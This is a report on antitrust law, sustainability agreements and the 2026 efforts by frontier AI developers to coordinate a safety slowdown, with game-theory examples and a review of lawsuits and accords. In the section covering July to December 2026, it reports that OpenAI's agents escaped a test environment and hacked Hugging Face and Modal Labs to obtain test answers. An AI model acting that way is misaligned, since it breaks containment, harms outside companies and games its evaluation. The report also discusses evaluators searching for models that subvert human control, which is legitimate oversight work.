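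European law allows such a restriction if its benefits are large enough and consumers get a fair share of them. The Commission calculated that a typical buyer would recover the price increase through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also estimated that the benefits to society from reduced pollution would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

The Dutch competition authority applied the same test in 2013 to a plan to close five old coal-fired power plants, part of the national Energy Agreement. It estimated that the closures would cost electricity users about €75 million a year through higher prices, and that the cleaner air would be worth about €30 million a year. The authority therefore advised that the plan would probably break the law.

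It gave no value to the fall in the plants' carbon dioxide emissions. Under the European emissions trading system, the closures would free up allowances that other companies could use, so total emissions might not fall. This was reasonable if the number of allowances was fixed, but it made the result depend heavily on a different climate policy. The government later got the plants to close by tightening its efficiency standards. Because the owners were then following a legal requirement, the closures did not raise the same antitrust problem.

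### Current European rules

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. Some agreements do not restrict competition and need no justification, such as a joint database of suppliers with good environmental records. An agreement that does restrict competition is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- it produces real benefits, such as less pollution or better products;
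- it restricts competition no more than those benefits require;
- consumers of the products concerned receive a fair share of the benefits;
- it does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of those products.

The third condition excludes many benefits to outsiders. Under the guidelines, companies can count a benefit to the public only if most of the product's consumers share in it. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so this benefit may count. Saving water by growing cotton differently may not count, because most of the European shoppers who pay more for the cotton don't live where it grows. Britain's competition authority is more generous to agreements on climate change and counts the benefits to all British consumers.

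The guidelines also provide a safe harbor for sustainability standards. Any company must be able to join the discussions, nobody may force a company to adopt the standard, and those that adopt it must be free to exceed it. They may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and outsiders must have fair access to the results. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

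The Dutch coal plan would probably still fail under these rules, because its measured benefits were much smaller than its costs. In a joint pause in AI development, the consumers affected would largely be the people who benefit, since almost everyone who uses AI would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. But the developers would have to show how much the pause reduced the risk, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. If the pause cost users €10 billion, it would have to lower the chance of a €1 trillion disaster by one percentage point to break even. It is also uncertain whether the Commission would treat AI safety as a sustainability goal.

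### When a pledge becomes an agreement

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which own large stakes in competing US coal companies. The states alleged that the three had conspired to press the companies to produce less coal, and that this had raised energy prices. They cited the managers' membership in climate initiatives, including the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, as evidence of an agreement. They sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and under the Clayton Act, which prohibits buying or using shares in ways that may substantially reduce competition.

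The managers denied the claims and asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage the states only had to allege facts that made an agreement and harm to competition plausible. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that they had and let most of their claims proceed. The decision meant that signing a public pledge could expose a company to years of litigation, though it did not establish that the managers had broken the law.

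The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is not enough to violate Section 1 without a plausible agreement behind it. In principle, then, firms can reciprocate each other's restraint with fairly little legal risk under Section 1, as long as each watches the others and responds independently.

Firms lose much of that safety if they say openly what they are doing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a theater chain sent eight film distributors a letter that demanded minimum ticket prices and named all eight as recipients. Each distributor therefore knew the others had received it, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors could form an illegal conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even without discussing it with one another.

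A firm can face antitrust action for inviting a rival to collude even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only major rival how the two could end a price war. Valassis settled. A conditional cooperator would naturally promise to hold back if its rivals do the same, but lawyers can present that kind of statement as an offer to collude.

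### The suit against four AI developers

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

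The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place in public on September 12. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favorably. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs object to a public agreement to "pace the frontier". They also believe the coordination began months earlier, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026).

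An essay followed by public replies looks somewhat like the invitation in *Interstate Circuit*, but the film distributors in that case received specific prices to charge and then charged them. Executives who endorse a slowdown in general terms may not have agreed on what any company will stop doing. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show that the companies had privately agreed on limits or dates, or had delayed particular models as a result.

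The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Customers overcharged by a price-fixing cartel can compare prices before and after it formed, but subscribers would have to show which better model the companies would have released, and when, if they had not agreed to slow down. This is difficult to prove for a technology that was still improving quickly.

US antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a federal framework but also wrote that the company did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. He may have meant safety work that OpenAI could do alone, but the plaintiffs could present the remark as evidence that the companies intended to act together without permission.

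No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Because the suit came six days after the executives' exchange, it gave the companies' lawyers a practical reason to discourage such statements, whatever the outcome.

### Requests for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might let developers compare safety tests, but it would not necessarily protect an agreement to delay their models. AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

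Some senators had already worked on the issue and at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Other senators strongly opposed the idea. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and said they should stop if they thought they were about to destroy the world.

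Cruz's suggestion that companies simply stop would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that stops alone has not agreed to anything. But it assumes that a developer would give up its lead whatever its rivals did, which neither a selfish firm nor a conditional cooperator would do.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, made a more specific objection on September 15, which he called his personal opinion. He said companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration raised the same concern with its charge of "moat-digging." In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the companies' request a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks.

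Ferguson is right that it matters whether an agreement to slow down is combined with new regulation. Without the regulation, outsiders can catch up and erode the leading companies' advantage. If regulation also keeps outsiders out, the leaders can slow down and save money without losing customers. An antitrust exemption would be less open to this objection if it protected only specific pauses that an independent body had found necessary, and expired after a fixed time.

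Most proposals from lawyers are narrower than a general exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several ways to build on existing law, including amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to plaintiffs' actual losses. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add a temporary, reviewable exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers.

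Congress could also model a new law on the 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. This would help developers warn one another about dangerous capabilities, but developers who received a warning would not have to pause.

The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

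Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance or review letters would be useful. One argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

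Guidance describes what federal officials plan to do, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers from suing in September, though it might have helped the companies defend themselves. A statute could limit private suits as well.

### Firmer promises carry more legal risk

Developers that want to hold back together must choose how firmly to bind themselves. Felstead's 2025 paper examines four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

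| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | Uncertain, because one developer's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
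| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |

A pause is more credible if a contract specifies what triggers it, who checks compliance and what happens to a developer that breaks it, but those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Checking compliance can create antitrust risk too, because rivals may have to reveal competitively sensitive information about unreleased models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason.

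Suppose each of two developers gives up 6 by pausing for a year, and each pause makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 to each of them. If both pause, each ends up 2 better off. If only one pauses, it ends up 2 worse off and its rival 4 better off. A developer that cares only about its own gain will therefore keep going whatever the other does.

A contract with a penalty of 3 would solve this problem. A developer that broke it would end up 1 ahead, compared with 2 if it paused, so both would pause. But suppose customers could sue, claiming that the pause had cost them 3 for each developer, and had a one in three chance of winning. The court would triple the damages, so each developer should expect to pay 3. The pause would then leave each of them 1 behind, and neither would sign. The penalty might also fail because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

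If the developers make separate promises instead, they avoid most of the legal cost but lose the penalty for breaking them. A selfish developer that expects its rival to pause will break its promise and gain 4 rather than 2. Two conditional cooperators could keep their promises, but only if each expected the other to do so and could see whether it had. The law therefore pushes developers towards the arrangement that relies most on reciprocity, while making it riskier for them to share the information reciprocity needs.

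Limiting damages to customers' actual losses, as the research act does for joint research, would reduce the expected legal cost in this example from 3 to 1. Each developer would then gain 1 by pausing under the contract, so both would sign. A law requiring the pause would remove the legal cost, and developers would no longer need to rely on one another's promises.

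## Frontier AI developers' mutual commitments

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, openly state that some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. In most of the older programs, researchers had to infer from firms' conduct whether the firms were responding to one another.

### Promises with a condition attached

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar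 ones.

OpenAI's clause only partly resembles conditional cooperation, because it allows the company to do less when a rival does less but doesn't oblige it to do more when a rival does more. The company may also have reasons other than fairness for the clause, since a developer prevents little harm by withholding a dangerous capability that people can already get from another developer.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June, Felstead recounts, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and their doing so could be verified. It argued that a company pausing alone would change who was in the lead without giving society time to deliberate.

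Anthropic's June statement is much like one line in the table that students filled in for the public goods game, except that any line could cost the students real money. Anthropic would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms and checked that the others had stopped. These conditions are demanding, so Anthropic could carry on for years without breaking its word.

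### From July to December 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, which it did without waiting for its rivals.

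A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

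John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A firm that is willing to hold back only if its rivals do the same needs this common knowledge first.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up AI research, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

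1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

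Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Only the second and third depend on others.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that three rivals replied the same day. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise. He called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

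Four rivals agreed within nine hours, but all were under the same political pressure, so their agreement is not clear evidence of reciprocity. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were urging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced models. Consistent with the preemption model, Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

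Other executives rejected coordination. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said each company had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Both Zuckerberg and Huang nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, along with leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

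- internal controls on what models can do, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. That and the president's invitation probably made it easier for Meta and Nvidia to sign.

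The accord had no deadlines until December 3. That day, the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

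### New models in October and November

The companies kept releasing models. Google DeepMind gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

These releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and Altman had written that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody outside the companies knows how fast they would otherwise have gone, and German industry's pledge on energy efficiency raises the same problem. The companies may also have trained some of these models before September.

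But a developer waiting for its rivals to slow down would have seen no sign of it in their releases. Agreement on how to slow down was also hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would find out how difficult it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

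### Whether OpenAI followed Anthropic's example

The case involving the evaluators is the best candidate for reciprocity, because one company made a specific commitment, a rival promised to match it, and both then took some action.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and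 error. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

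The timing of Altman's promise supports a peer effect. He made it two and a half hours after Amodei's essay and referred directly to Anthropic's commitment. The accord came 17 days after the promise, so it cannot explain the promise unless Altman already knew what the White House was planning.

OpenAI had other reasons to make the commitment, however. Its agents had caused the summer's most alarming incident. Days before the essay, it had published a policy statement supporting common requirements for independent assessment. On September 11, Altman had told an interviewer that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI was therefore already moving toward such a commitment, and Anthropic's announcement may have affected only the commitment's form and date.

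The accord explains what OpenAI delivered in November better than Altman's pledge does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not mention employee-like access, and OpenAI's program is closer to the accord than to the pledge. By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the company's own September commitment and the accord.

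OpenAI's behavior could reflect conditional cooperation, since most conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments give somewhat less than the other player. It could also reflect only a fear of looking less careful than its main rival, which would also lead a company to make the promise quickly and then do less where few people were looking. Competitors acted similarly after the narrow shareholder votes, adding new initiatives without measurably reducing harm.

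Reciprocity would be a more plausible explanation if Anthropic cut METR's access for its own reasons and OpenAI then restricted its assessors, while the accord stayed the same. A company protecting its reputation might instead keep its program and advertise the difference.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protection of their models from theft and research on risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model, the average was 17%,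 and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, though it might have good security reasons for not doing so. But rivals have to rely on much the same public information, so a company willing to cooperate only if others did would have found little reassurance that they were.

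Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score about 50% if it matched the best of the 12 on each criterion.

That last figure is relevant to peer effects because companies can read one another's policies. A firm that wanted to match the best of its rivals could easily have copied the text, but none had come close. Matching the best on every point is a stricter standard than matching the average, though, and students in the public goods game were responding to the average. The study also graded only written policies, so a company with a low grade might still follow its policy more faithfully than one with a high grade.

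Neither study followed companies over time to see whether one did more after another improved, so neither tests reciprocity.

### How the industry differs from the older ones

| Condition | Frontier AI | Older programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Leaders of four companies backed a slowdown; six companies signed the accord | 26 nuclear utilities in 2010; about 180 members of Responsible Care |
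| What rivals can see | Released models, but little of the training | Toxic releases in a public register; nuclear plants' results, among members |
| Gain from being first | Possibly very large and lasting | Small for a nuclear utility |
| Firms outside | Chinese developers | No US nuclear utility; more than 1,300 US chemical firms |
| Harm from one firm's accident | Falls on the whole industry, and perhaps on everyone | Falls on the whole industry |
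| Penalty for doing too little | Bad publicity | In nuclear power, dearer insurance or an order to close |

Hidden training is a serious obstacle to reciprocity because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months, including to build the next one, before anyone outside sees it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which rivals could not have learned from a product launch.

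Evaluators can close some of this gap, but commercial secrecy limits what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the omissions. Rivals therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence, which they may be willing to do because METR is also working inside OpenAI. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, have much less to hide from one another and can check for themselves.

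AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring how developers divide their computing power, which is simpler than measuring safety. A developer might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the accounts. The publication requirement would discourage a developer from passing off other work as safety research, because competitors would benefit from it too. The group also proposes rules against loopholes, such as paying another company to generate training data and counting that as serving customers.

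How quickly auditors need to catch a developer that cheats depends on how much it can gain by cheating. Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back, and each gains 2 a month in safety as long as both keep the agreement. After each month there is a 10% chance that the agreement ends for some outside reason, so it lasts ten months on average and is worth 20 to each developer. A developer that secretly breaks it gains 5 a month until its rival finds out, and then both race and gain nothing.

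Even a selfish developer holds back if its rival would take four months to discover cheating, because cheating is then worth about 17. If discovery takes five months, cheating is worth about 20.5, and a selfish developer cheats. If the secret work also brings a lasting lead worth 10, the rival must find out within two months to deter cheating. Large gains from being first therefore make good inspection more important, but in AI they also give companies a reason to keep inspectors' findings secret.

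### Why developers might hold back together

Because there are few frontier developers, each has more reason to spend on safety. In the earlier example of an industry with 50 equal firms, a firm got back only ten cents of benefit for each dollar it spent on safety. If four equal firms shared the same total benefit, each would get back $1.25 per dollar and so would gain by spending it. Some safety measures may therefore not need reciprocity, just as chemical companies had reason to prevent accidents whatever their competitors did.

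The companies also know that one developer's accident can hurt the others. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Three Mile Island gave nuclear utilities a similar reason to inspect one another. Two proposals for AI are closer to peer enforcement than to reciprocity. Musk has proposed giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, since they have an incentive "to keep the others honest". Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers.

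Developers have another safeguard that most older industries lacked. More than a thousand of their employees have publicly said they want the option to slow down, so if a company broke a joint commitment, some of the people who knew would have reason to report it. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers could provide much of the verification if penalties were severe.

### Why they might not

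Slowing down differs from most spending on safety because a developer that delays a model loses money and may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't delay. A utility that spends $10 million on training its operators, for example, does not lose customers to a neighboring utility as a result. The calculation for four firms may therefore not hold for a slowdown, even if it holds for better testing.

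AI developers have very large sums at stake. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI also presented products meant to make AI more independent on the day its president signed the accord. Banks left the net-zero alliances when membership threatened a much smaller part of their business than is at stake for AI developers.

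If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until rivals can no longer catch up. Reciprocity sustains cooperation because a firm that takes advantage of others now can expect them to stop cooperating later. That threat would do little to deter a developer that expects to be far ahead by then. Neither the Honduran villagers who kept contributing for ten rounds nor the nuclear utilities had the prospect of such a lead.

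Even if US developers trusted one another, foreign rivals would limit how long they could hold back. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude among Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn from US models and may steal US methods, so a US slowdown would slow them too. Suppose US developers lead by eight months and a slowdown delays them by six. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks to two months, but if the US slowdown also delays Chinese developers by three months, the lead shrinks only to five. Nobody has measured this effect, and Chinese developers would have more reason to do their own research if there were less to copy.
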